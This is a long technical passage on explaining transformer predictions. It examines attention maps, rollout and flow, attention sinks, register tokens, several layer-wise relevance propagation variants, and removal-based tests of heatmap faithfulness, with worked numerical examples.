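If two tokens each receive an attention weight of 0.5, and information from one raises the "car" score by 4 while information from the other lowers it by 3, the attention map still shows both tokens as equally bright. The map is also the same for "bus", because the model computes the attention weights before the class scores. Guided backpropagation hardly responds to the choice of class either, but it took experiments to show this.

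In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) make the same objections to relying on attention in models of gene activity, namely that it doesn't depend on the output and captures only one step of the computation. Other researchers had used attention weights to rank the genes associated with a cell type. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues instead used LRP to explain a chosen prediction.

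### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to combine the weights of all layers into one map of the original tokens. Both begin by averaging the heads in each layer. To represent the skip connection, they then average the resulting matrix W with the identity matrix I:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the top layer down to the input. Suppose a model has two tokens and two layers, both with the attention matrix [[0.8, 0.2], [0.4, 0.6]]. Averaging with the identity gives [[0.9, 0.1], [0.2, 0.8]], and multiplying this matrix by itself gives

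[[0.83, 0.17], [0.34, 0.66]]

The first entry is the sum of the weights of two paths from the first position at the top to the first token. One path stays at the first position and has a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The other passes through the second position and has a weight of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

Without the identity matrix, the product would be [[0.72, 0.28], [0.56, 0.44]], and the second position would appear to draw mainly on the first token. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the rollout formula without the identity and lists skip connections among the parts that rollout ignores. That criticism doesn't apply to Abnar and Zuidema's version, which includes the identity. But their version assumes that attention and the skip connection always contribute equally, and it does leave out the value vectors and feed-forward layers, as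 You, Zeng and colleagues point out.

Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the most that could flow from a position at the top to each input token. Each path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. The direct path from the first position to the first token can carry 0.9 and the path through the second position can carry 0.1, which gives 1.0. The two paths to the second token can each carry 0.1, which gives 0.2. These values don't have to add up to 1, because the method calculates each maximum separately. Flow also takes far longer to compute than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the number of tokens makes rollout four times as slow and flow sixteen times as slow.

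In the verb experiment, rollout and flow both agreed better with gradients and leave-one-out effects than raw attention did. In the last layer, the rank correlation with gradients was 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT trained to recognise sentiment, the correlations were only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14, so the improvement was too small to matter much.

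In one of their sentences, "the article on NNP large systems" (NNP stands for a proper noun), the model correctly predicted a singular verb. Rollout and flow both gave high weights to "article", which calls for a singular verb, and to "systems", which would call for a plural one. Because the weights have no sign, neither method could show that the two nouns were evidence for different answers.

Rollout is also biased towards early tokens in models that generate text. A causal mask prevents each position from reading later tokens, so every position can read the first token, but fewer can read later ones. With two tokens, for example, the first position can read only itself. If the second position divides its attention equally between both tokens in every layer, it keeps 0.75 of its own share per layer after averaging with the identity. After 12 layers, 0.75¹² ≈ 0.03 remains, so rollout assigns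 97% to the first token, even though the second position attended equally to both tokens in every layer. Abnar and Zuidema, who tested only models without this mask, recommend correcting for how many tokens each position can read.

*AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a model that takes images and generates text. The maps had large artefacts at the last two image patches, possibly because of the causal mask. On OpenImages, a collection of labelled photographs, rollout had a mean average precision of 43.6, compared with 65.5 for the paper's own method. Rollout was not designed for this kind of model, which partly explains its low score.

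More recent papers differ on how closely rollout reflects what a model does. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) favours it for a vision transformer because attention matrices are part of the forward pass and determine how information reaches the classification token. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "influence" and "information flow" to describe only what the rollout matrix encodes, not exactly how the hidden vectors develop. This narrower reading is safer because, although the matrices come from the model, the equal weighting of the skip connection doesn't.

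### The dispute over attention as explanation

Much of the evidence on whether attention explains decisions comes from three 2019 papers. Their experiments mainly used recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and carry information forward in a hidden state. In the simplest design, one attention layer computes a weighted average of the hidden states, and a classifier bases its decision on that average.

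In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights were faithful explanations, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both claims on text classification, question answering and natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their main network was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions.

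The first test compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradient and by leave-one-out effect. The measure was Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For negative film reviews from the IMDb website, the average τ was 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leave-one-out effects. Without ties, a τ of 0.37 means that about 68% of word pairs are in the same order in both rankings. For newsgroup posts about baseball, the two values were 0.08 and 0.05. Gradients and leave-one-out effects generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

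When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to 0.65 on both datasets. They suspect the LSTM causes the disagreement because each hidden state can contain information from the whole text, so the weight on a word's position no longer measures that word's importance.

For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. In one negative review, the LSTM put most of its attention on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Alternative weights that highlighted "was" produced the same probability, and shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. For each text, they then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05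 for question answering. For many texts, they found weights almost as different from the originals as possible. The main exception was hospital notes that the network had classified as showing diabetes. In these notes, a few words were decisive, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

Different attention weights can produce the same score. Suppose three hidden states would give scores of 3, 1 and −1 if each had all the attention. Weights of (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) then both give a score of 1. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so many sets of weights can give the same score.

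Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by testing only whether the weights correctly rank the attention layer's inputs by importance, not how those inputs relate to the original words. They set selected weights to zero and rescaled the others. For example, removing 0.5 from weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 leaves 0.6 and 0.4. Removing the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, but in the vast majority of cases it didn't change the decision, even in models that attended to ten or fewer sentences.

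They then removed weights, highest first, until the model's decision changed. This usually took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking the weights by their gradients often took fewer still. In each of the 16 models whose encoder mixed information between words or sentences, texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered texts where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without such an encoder, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better. This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion that mixing is the problem. In some models, even the best ranking needed so many removals that the list of removed weights would have been too long to serve as an explanation.

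Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. The network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Choosing new weights separately for every text ignores those parameters, so the search doesn't show that any trained network would attend in this way. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

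Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the networks needed attention by setting all attention weights equal. The F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the newsgroup posts. If equal weights work as well as learned ones, it means little that shuffled weights do too. They therefore excluded a news dataset and the newsgroup posts, where Jain and Wallace had found the weakest correlations.

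To measure how much attention varies by chance, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. The attention maps were stable for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of short film-review sentences, but varied considerably for patients without diabetes. Finding very different weights for those patients is therefore less surprising.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained an adversary, a complete network that learned to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. This was harder than changing the weights separately for each text, but it worked. On IMDb, one adversary's attention differed from the original's by 0.615 on a scale from 0 to 0.693, while its predicted probabilities differed by an average of 0.022 and its F1 score was 0.905. A properly trained network can therefore make nearly identical predictions with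 very different attention, which is a substantial concession to Jain and Wallace.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's strongest evidence for attention comes from giving the weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its context. If the weights mark important words, they should help this network classify the text. Its F1 scores were:

| Attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
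| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights helped the simple network more than the weights it had learned for itself, and the adversary's weights were much worse on every task except anaemia. Ordinary attention therefore contains information about which words matter for the task. But the test doesn't establish whether attention explains the LSTM's decisions, because a faithful map of those decisions would fail if the LSTM relied on an odd cue that was useless to other networks. And since the adversary is a different network, its weights could be faithful to its own calculation even though they don't help the simple one.

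Much of the dispute concerns the meaning of "explanation". Jain and Wallace want to know which words were responsible for a prediction, so they require faithfulness. For Serrano and Smith, a good explanation is a short list of inputs whose removal would change the decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter think that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether the user wants a plausible or a faithful one. They conclude that the results don't invalidate attention as a plausible rationale, but should worry anyone who hopes to find the "one true, faithful interpretation" in it.

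Later work suggests that a network's task and training affect how easily its attention can change without changing its output. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train adversaries for question answering and natural language inference but couldn't make their attention differ from the original model's. In *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), a model also trained to predict masked words was harder to imitate with different attention. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) modified LSTMs to make their hidden states more distinct, and shuffling the attention weights then changed the output significantly.

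These results don't transfer directly to transformers. Serrano and Smith warn that models with several heads, or with attention in many layers, may behave differently. However, transformers mix information between positions in every layer, so the cause Jain and Wallace suspected is present in them too. You et al. also cite an earlier finding that transformers can perform surprisingly well with fixed attention patterns instead of learned ones, which resembles the result with equal weights.

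### Attention sinks

Large language models often put most of their attention on the first token, even when it has no meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to the beginning-of-sequence token in a typical prompt. A heatmap of these weights shows one bright token at the start and leaves the rest of the text almost blank.

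Softmax forces a head's weights to add up to 1, so a head can't give every token zero weight. It can get nearly the same effect by giving most of its weight to a token with a short value vector. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its key vectors are short too, but they point in nearly the same direction as the queries, which is enough to produce large weights. According to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), the first token suits this role because of the causal mask. The mask lets every later position attend to the first token but prevents the first token from attending to them, so its vector doesn't depend on the rest of the text.

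Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks keep the model from mixing its tokens too much. With many layers and long texts, repeated averaging would otherwise make the vectors at different positions almost identical. They tested this in Gemma 7B by changing one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and measuring how far the change spread. The change affected the other positions much more when they removed the beginning-of-sequence token.

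A token can therefore affect the output even if it contributes almost nothing to it. Suppose a sink has a value of 0 and a weight of 0.8, and another token has a value of 1 and a weight of 0.2. The output is 0.2, all of it from the second token. Without the sink, the second token would have a weight of 1, and the output would be 1. The attention map makes the sink look like the main source of information, while the norm-based analysis gives it a contribution of zero. Neither shows that the sink reduces the output from 1 to 0.2.

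Removing the sink from the heatmap and rescaling the other weights makes the map easier to read but can mislead in another way. If the weights are 0.8 on the sink and 0.12 and 0.08 on two words, rescaling turns the last two into 0.6 and 0.4. A head that was almost inactive then appears to attend strongly to both words.

Researchers disagree about whether sinks carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that take both images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink encodes global information that affects the output. It also reports that these models form sinks on image patches with little content. High attention on a patch of wall therefore doesn't mean that the model used information about the wall.

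### High-norm patches and register tokens

Vision transformers have a related artefact. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that some patches in uninformative background areas acquire unusually long vectors, and concluded that the model uses these positions for internal calculations. *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025) summarises the evidence. These patches closely resemble their neighbours, so discarding their original content loses little information. Their vectors were worse than others for reconstructing the image but better for tasks that depend on the image as a whole.

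The attention maps of some models have bright spots scattered over the background. These maps correctly show which positions the heads attend to, but the vector at a position in the sky may contain a summary of the whole image instead of a description of the sky.

Darcet and colleagues added several empty tokens, called registers, to the model's input for it to use instead of image patches. In models trained with registers, the long vectors no longer appeared among the patches and the attention maps were smoother. But a model trained with registers is a different network, so its attention map can't explain the original network's decisions. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by editing the activations of the neurons that create the long vectors. This also changes the calculation, although the learned weights stay the same.

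How common the artefact appears depends partly on its definition. The original work counted vectors longer than 150, a threshold that may not suit a model whose vectors have a different scale. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) uses the longest 2% in each model. This allows comparison between architectures but labels some patches as outliers even in a model without the artefact, so the label alone doesn't show that a model needs registers.

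### Where attention maps help

Attention maps are most useful for studying what a particular head does. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. Its map shows that the head gives the previous token a very high weight if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. The value vector was longest for the apostrophe and shortest for the beginning-of-sequence token. Together, the weights and lengths indicate that the head changes the current token's vector substantially after an apostrophe and leaves it almost unchanged elsewhere.

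Attention can also show which words correspond between a sentence and its translation. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English system and compared its attention with reference alignments. Earlier studies had found that alignments from attention weights were noisy, but including the lengths of the transformed vectors made them more accurate. In one example, the system had just written "a" and was about to write "student". The earlier layers attended to "ein", the German word for "a", and the later layers to "Schüler", the word for "student". Averaging over all layers would have mixed the word already translated with the next one.

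## Carrying relevance through attention layers

LRP's rules suit layers that add up contributions. A transformer also multiplies and divides quantities that depend on the input, and the rules for ReLU networks do not conserve relevance through these operations.

### Why conservation fails

In a ReLU network without biases, the basic LRP rule assigns each input the same relevance as gradient × input, and these relevances add up to the score, a property called conservation. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) analysed transformers module by module and found that existing explanation methods can severely violate conservation.

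One cause is that attention weights and the value vectors they multiply both depend on the input, so gradient × input counts their product twice. For 2 × 3 = 6, the derivative is 3 with respect to the 2 and 2 with respect to the 3. Multiplying each factor by its derivative gives 6, so the total is 12.

Softmax adds to the problem because it makes each attention weight depend on the attention scores (the scaled products of queries and keys) of all positions. Its outputs are also nonzero when its inputs are all zero. For example, if there are only two positions and both have a score of 0, each gets a weight of 0.5 that can't be attributed to either score.

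Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's vector and divides by its standard deviation. It turns both (3, 1) and (6, 2) into (1, −1). Since scaling the vector doesn't change the output, the relevance shares that gradient × input assigns to the layer's inputs always add up to zero, however much relevance arrives from the layer above.

### Weighting attention by class

Chefer, Gur and Wolf proposed an early remedy in 2021 that combines LRP with attention maps. In each layer, their method multiplies the relevance of every attention weight by the derivative of the class score with respect to that weight, and keeps only the positive products. It then combines the layers as attention rollout does. Unlike rollout, the method gives a result that depends on the class, but the result has no negative values, so it can't show evidence against the class. They tested the method on vision transformers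 and a text classifier. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) call it a breakthrough in *Revisiting LRP*, though Chefer and Wolf also co-wrote that paper.

*Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) keeps this final step but masks the relevance that passes through attention heads not selected as important. This can make a heatmap cleaner, but the heatmap then also depends on how the method selects heads.

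### Holding the attention weights fixed

Ali and colleagues' remedy, now usually called CP-LRP, is to "detach" the attention weights and normalisation statistics, treating them as constants even though the model computes them from the input. A head then computes an ordinary weighted sum of value vectors, and the basic rule applies.

The same step repairs layer normalisation. With the standard deviation fixed at 1, the first output for the vector (3, 1) is x₁ − (x₁ + x₂)/2, or x₁/2 − x₂/2. The inputs receive relevance of 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the output of 1. The implementer must still choose whether to fix the mean as well. If it is fixed, it acts as a bias of −2 and x₁ receives 3.

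LRP also has to handle the feed-forward layers, where many transformers use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. For an input of 1, one such function, SiLU, outputs 0.73 but has a slope of 0.93, so gradient × input would assign a relevance of 0.93, which is more than the unit's output. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends passing relevance through such functions unchanged, and notes that early implementations of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks.

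CP-LRP explains how the model used the information passed through attention, but not what determined the attention weights. In the earlier attention sink example, the other token has a value of 1 and a weight of 0.2. CP-LRP assigns the whole output of 0.2 to that token and nothing to the sink, although removing the sink would raise the output to 1.

Some recent methods still have this limitation. DAVE leaves out the effect of changing attention weights, and the game-based version of the αβ rule in *Playing the Network Backward* also passes relevance only through the values. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the game-based rule scored 0.711 for locating objects with fixed attention weights and 0.624 with ordinary gradients through the attention block. The higher score doesn't establish that fixed weights better reflect the model's computation.

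### Splitting products and passing relevance through softmax

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, also assigns relevance to the attention weights. Their tests covered large language models such as Llama 2 and Mixtral as well as vision transformers. You and colleagues set out the rules as follows, where Z contains the attention scores, A = softmax(Z) the attention weights, V the values and O = AV the output of the head:

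1. Each product AⱼᵢVᵢₚ receives its proportional share of the relevance of Oⱼₚ, and the weight and the value get half of this share each: R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / (2Oⱼₚ) × R(Oⱼₚ). The formula for R(Vᵢₚ) is the same except that it sums over j.
2. The relevance of the weights passes through softmax to the attention scores: R(Zⱼᵢ) = Zⱼᵢ × (R(Aⱼᵢ) − Aⱼᵢ Σₖ R(Aⱼₖ)).
3. Each attention score is itself a sum of products, so its relevance is divided equally between the query and the key.

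A small constant in the denominators prevents division by zero, as in the ε rule. The softmax rule comes from a first-order Taylor expansion. Its second term accounts for how raising one attention score lowers the weights of the other positions.

In the sink example, the other token's value and weight receive 0.1 each, and the sink's value and weight receive nothing. Suppose the attention scores are 1.39 for the sink and 0 for the other token, which gives the weights of 0.8 and 0.2. By the softmax rule, the sink's score receives 1.39 × (0 − 0.8 × 0.1) = −0.11 and the other token's score receives 0. AttnLRP therefore shows that the sink lowers the output, which CP-LRP cannot do.

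But this result changes if we shift all the attention scores by a constant. Subtracting 1.39 from both scores leaves the attention weights and the output the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The sink's score is now 0 and receives no relevance, while the other token's score is −1.39 and receives −0.11. The negative relevance has moved from one token to the other, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Such a shift can occur in a real model, since adding the same vector to every key changes all the attention scores in a row by the same amount.

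These rules conserve relevance locally according to You and colleagues, but Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, call the softmax step non-conservative. The example shows that Jantsch and colleagues are right about this step, because relevance of 0.1 enters the softmax and −0.11 comes out. The difference goes to an implicit bias in the Taylor expansion.

### Relevance for positions

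Neither CP-LRP nor AttnLRP assigns relevance to a token's position. Attention on its own ignores word order, so transformers must encode positions separately. Some add a position vector to each token's vector, while many newer ones, including the Llama models, rotate the queries and keys by angles that depend on position.

Bakish and colleagues treat the input as pairs of tokens and positions. Where a model adds the two vectors, their method divides the relevance between them in proportion to their contributions, as the basic rule does at a skip connection. Earlier methods left out the position's share. In three sizes of the vision transformer DeiT, positions accounted for about 17%, 22% and 9% of the total relevance. Where a model encodes position by rotating queries and keys, the method gives each rotation half of the query's relevance and half of the key's, separately in every layer.

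Bakish and colleagues construct a model whose attention depends only on position and whose values are the same for every token. Existing LRP rules give every token zero relevance, even though the model produces an output.

They compared their method with AttnLRP by removing or restoring tokens in order of relevance. It did better on Llama 2 7B, which they had fine-tuned on film reviews, and on Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning. In one test on Llama 2, the error fell from 7.63 to 6.52. For the smaller Tiny-LLaMa, they report a 51% improvement, but that figure is for a version using positional relevance alone. The full method reduced the error by 39%, from 8.07 to 4.92. On DeiT, the new heatmaps were consistently better at identifying patches that could be removed without harm, but in half the comparisons they were slightly worse at identifying the most important ones.

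Heatmaps based on positional relevance alone did about as well as AttnLRP on the language models. The relevance of a rotation comes from the query and key it rotates, which also contain information about the words, so this result doesn't mean that word order mattered as much as the words.

The final heatmap sums only the positive relevance across layers and vector entries. Its values therefore can't be negative, and they need not add up to the score, even though Bakish and colleagues prove that their rules conserve relevance before this step.

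### The order of multiplication

You et al. tested whether LRP agrees with leave-one-out effects in transformers. They first showed that the result of AttnLRP's equal split depends on the order of multiplication. Suppose a model computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If it multiplies 2 by 3 first, AttnLRP assigns half of the relevance of 24 to the 4 and splits the other half equally between the 2 and the 3, so the shares are (6, 6, 12). If the model multiplies 3 by 4 first, the shares are (12, 6, 6).

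Setting any of the numbers to zero makes the product zero, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 24 in both cases. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives each number 8, whatever the order. AttnLRP therefore violates implementation invariance even without the ReLUs and biases used in earlier counterexamples.

To see whether this matters on real data, You and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST digits using linear attention, which leaves out softmax, so (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) give the same output. They built a version for each order of multiplication, with the same weights, and both classified 85% of the digits correctly. The AttnLRP heatmaps of the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, while leave-one-out effects and Integrated Gradients were identical.

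The order of multiplication is a matter of computational convenience, and nobody reading the heatmap would expect it to affect which pixels look important. That makes it hard to defend the different heatmaps by arguing, as one could for other LRP rules, that different calculations deserve different explanations. However, You and colleagues acknowledge that softmax stands between the two multiplications in an ordinary transformer, so the order can't be swapped there. The experiment shows that the equal split is arbitrary, but it doesn't show how much error the split causes in an ordinary language model.

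Invariance also didn't guarantee agreement with leave-one-out effects. Integrated Gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with them in both versions of the network, while AttnLRP had a correlation of 0.07 in one version and −0.07 in the other.

### Agreement with leave-one-out effects

For a more realistic test, You and colleagues used BERT models fine-tuned to classify sentiment in the short sentences of SST and the longer reviews of IMDb. They masked one token at a time to measure its leave-one-out effect on the predicted class's logit, then correlated these effects with each heatmap. They also removed tokens in order of relevance. The removal score below is the average output when the least relevant tokens are removed first minus the average output when the most relevant are removed first, so higher is better.

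| Method | SST: correlation | SST: removal score | IMDb: correlation | IMDb: removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out effects much better than AttnLRP on SST, but the two were almost equal on IMDb. You et al. suggest that longer texts contain more correlated features. On the removal test, AttnLRP was slightly ahead on SST and CP-LRP on IMDb. Within the overall SST score, AttnLRP was better at finding the tokens whose removal lowered the output most, while CP-LRP was better at finding those that could be removed without harm.

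The first row of the table is a reason to be careful with the correlations. Ranking tokens by their leave-one-out effects gave a lower removal score than either version of LRP, and on IMDb its score was less than half of theirs. This may be because leave-one-out effects miss evidence that several words share. A heatmap can therefore differ from the leave-one-out effects and still identify evidence that the model used.

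You et al. attribute AttnLRP's lower correlation to its softmax rule. They suggest that the rule spreads relevance evenly when all attention scores are equal, even if no token matters. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, which makes the shares of equal scores add up to zero. More convincingly, they argue that the rule relies on slopes at the current attention scores, which can be misleading when removing a token changes its score a lot. For example, with two scores of 10, each position has a weight of 0.5 and a slope of 0.25. Based on this slope, reducing one score to 0 would give it a weight of 0.5 − 10 × 0.25 = −2, which is impossible. The actual weight would be about 0.00005.

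They also combined the two methods by fixing the attention weights in some of BERT's 12 layers and using AttnLRP in the others. On SST, fixing them in the last six layers raised the correlation to 0.55, while fixing them in the first six raised it only to 0.29. You and colleagues conclude that softmax causes the most trouble in the middle and later layers. The IMDb results support this less clearly, since fixing the weights in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and fixing them in the first seven raised it to 0.30. A mixture also did best on the SST removal test, scoring 0.98 when only the first layer used AttnLRP.

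The study covers one arithmetic example, a small linear-attention network and BERT, so You et al. leave open whether the results extend to other architectures. They also warn that masking tokens may produce inputs unlike those the model was trained on, and that they didn't compare all the available LRP rules. They offer no remedy but suggest treating a whole attention block as one unit when propagating relevance, much as merging batch normalisation with a convolution avoids a similar problem.

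### Adjusting the split

Layer-wise target propagation, a method from Jantsch and colleagues, makes the division of relevance adjustable. It starts with the vector that the final matrix uses to compute the target token's logit and carries it back through the network while holding the activations fixed. The dot product of the result with a token's input vector gives that token's share. Wherever the model multiplies two quantities, weights determine how much passes through each. By default, half goes to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys, the same division that AttnLRP's equal splits produce. Passing everything through the values would treat attention as CP-LRP does.

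Many current language models also multiply units together in their feed-forward layers, where one set acts as a gate for another. Jantsch and colleagues varied the share of relevance passed through the attention values and the gated units, changing both together, on a set of factual sentences. Input tokens were ranked most accurately when this share was 50–70%, and the model's internal components when it was about 20%. The best split therefore depends on what the user wants to rank.

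Tests on Llama 3.1 8B measured how well the highest-ranked tokens alone preserved the probability of the correct next token, and how far this probability fell when those tokens were removed. Subtracting the second result from the first gave 28.1 for factual sentences, 74.8 for reading comprehension and 30.2 for film reviews. The best competitor in each case was a simple map of attention weights, which scored 19.6, 72.4 and 11.9. However, the main comparisons include no version of LRP, so they don't show whether the method improves on AttnLRP, which it closely resembles.

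More direct evidence comes from activation patching, which replaces the output of one component with its output from another run and records the effect on the prediction. On sentences where Llama had to work out which of two people receives something, the method's relevance scores for all 1,024 attention heads correlated at 0.80 with the effects of patching. The rank correlation was only 0.39, because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was largely noise. Among the heads that had an effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the signs always agreed. Relevance patching, another method from 2025, also uses LRP to find influential components without running the model separately for each one.

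These results concern rankings. The method can show which tokens mattered more than others, but not what fraction of the logit each one supplied. Jantsch and colleagues found that the softmax step loses about 2.3% of the relevance in each layer, which they call a small proportion. But the losses accumulate, and at the input the total relevance differed from the logit by an average of 73%. For gradient × input, the difference was 101%.

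The method also explains a logit, so it misses components that help the correct answer only by lowering the logits of other answers. Jantsch and colleagues considered explaining the probability instead, but its gradient almost vanishes when the model is confident.

### Using relevance to change a model's answers

Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, used AttnLRP to study models that answer questions about images or sounds. Such models sometimes describe objects that aren't there. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model for images and text, the image received only 10% of the relevance and the text the rest. Allouche and Keshet then adjusted the model's keys and values while it generated an answer, to shift relevance to the image without changing the model's predictions too much.

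The image's share rose to 17%, but the procedure was designed to raise it, so the increase isn't evidence that the heatmaps are faithful. The answers provide better evidence. Average accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present rose from 79.8% to 87.9%. The proportion of caption sentences that mentioned a non-existent object fell from 52% to 42.7%, although the captions also mentioned fewer of the objects that were there.

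Shifting AttnLRP's relevance improved the model's answers, which would be unlikely if that relevance had nothing to do with how the model used the image. Allouche and Keshet also report that raising or lowering the relevance of particular groups of tokens changed the model's predictions. But these adjustments directly alter the model's internal calculations, so they might help for reasons the heatmap doesn't capture. The improvement is therefore stronger evidence that relevance is a useful signal for the image as a whole than that the details of any one heatmap are accurate.

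Those details are especially hard to judge in biology, where nobody can tell by looking whether a heatmap over genes, like those that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues computed, highlights the right ones. Simulated data avoid this problem because the researcher decides which inputs matter. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, trained transformers to predict simulated time series and used AttnLRP to recover which past values influenced each variable. This worked as well as or better than specialised methods for finding causes. However, Wang and colleagues averaged the absolute relevance over many samples, which hides errors in single heatmaps and removes the signs. Their theoretical guarantee is for gradients, which LRP only approximates in a transformer.

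## Tests that remove evidence or plant a known answer

Researchers test heatmaps in two main ways that don't depend on how convincing the heatmaps look. They remove the parts of the input that a heatmap ranks highest and measure how far the class score falls, or they construct data in which they already know which parts matter.

### Region perturbation

Samek and colleagues extended the removal test from single black-and-white pixels to photographs. Their version, region perturbation, replaces the patch that the heatmap ranks highest with random values, records the class score and moves on to the next patch. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) measures how far the score has fallen on average along the way:

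AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × ⟨Σₖ₌₀ᴸ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾))⟩

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the intact image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, L is the total number of replacements, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. If the score starts at 10 and is 6, 5 and 5 after three successive replacements, the AOPC is (0 + 4 + 5 + 5)/4 = 3.5. Replacing the same patches in reverse order might give scores of 10, 9 and 5, for an AOPC of 1.5. Both sequences end with the same damaged image, so the difference comes only from the order.

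"Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned" (2015) used this test to compare saliency maps, deconvolution and LRP on 5,040 images each from ImageNet and two collections of scenes, MIT Places and SUN397. The test replaced 100 patches of 9 by 9 pixels in each image, or 15.7% of its area, and was repeated ten times to average out the effect of the random values.

LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections. Deconvolution came second, well above a random order. Saliency maps came last, and on SUN397 they did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the network, which was trained on MIT Places rather than SUN397. Derivatives describe how the score varies right around an image, and training hadn't shaped the network's behaviour around SUN397 images. On MIT Places, the same network's saliency maps beat the random order, at least for the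 first patches. The researchers think deconvolution falls behind LRP because it discards negative evidence and doesn't normalise its signal.

### What the test rewards

All five researchers had helped invent LRP. They argue that the test doesn't favour their method, because it uses only the ranking of the patches and doesn't depend on conservation. They think it slightly disadvantages LRP, because a score of zero isn't neutral in a network with many classes.

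But the test is closer to what LRP measures than to what a saliency map measures. Overwriting 81 pixels with noise destroys whatever evidence they contained, while a saliency map predicts the effect of a slight change. If Samek and colleagues had instead brightened each pixel by a tiny amount, the gradient would have predicted the result almost perfectly.

LRP also benefited from its signed scores, which rank evidence for the class first and evidence against it last. The saliency and deconvolution maps in this comparison contained only magnitudes. The three-unit network from the earlier sections shows the effect. At (2, 1), basic LRP gives (6, −5), so the test removes x₁ first, the score changes from 1 to 2 and then 0, and the AOPC is (0 − 1 + 1)/3 = 0. The saliency map is (3, 5), so the test removes x₂ first, the score changes from 1 to 6 and then 0, and the AOPC is (0 − 5 + 1)/3 = −1.33.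 Gradient × input would have matched LRP here, but the 2015 comparison didn't include it. One LRP variant used the ε rule with ε = 0.01, which should be close to gradient × input in most ReLU layers. Part of LRP's lead over saliency maps may therefore come from the sign and the multiplication by the input.

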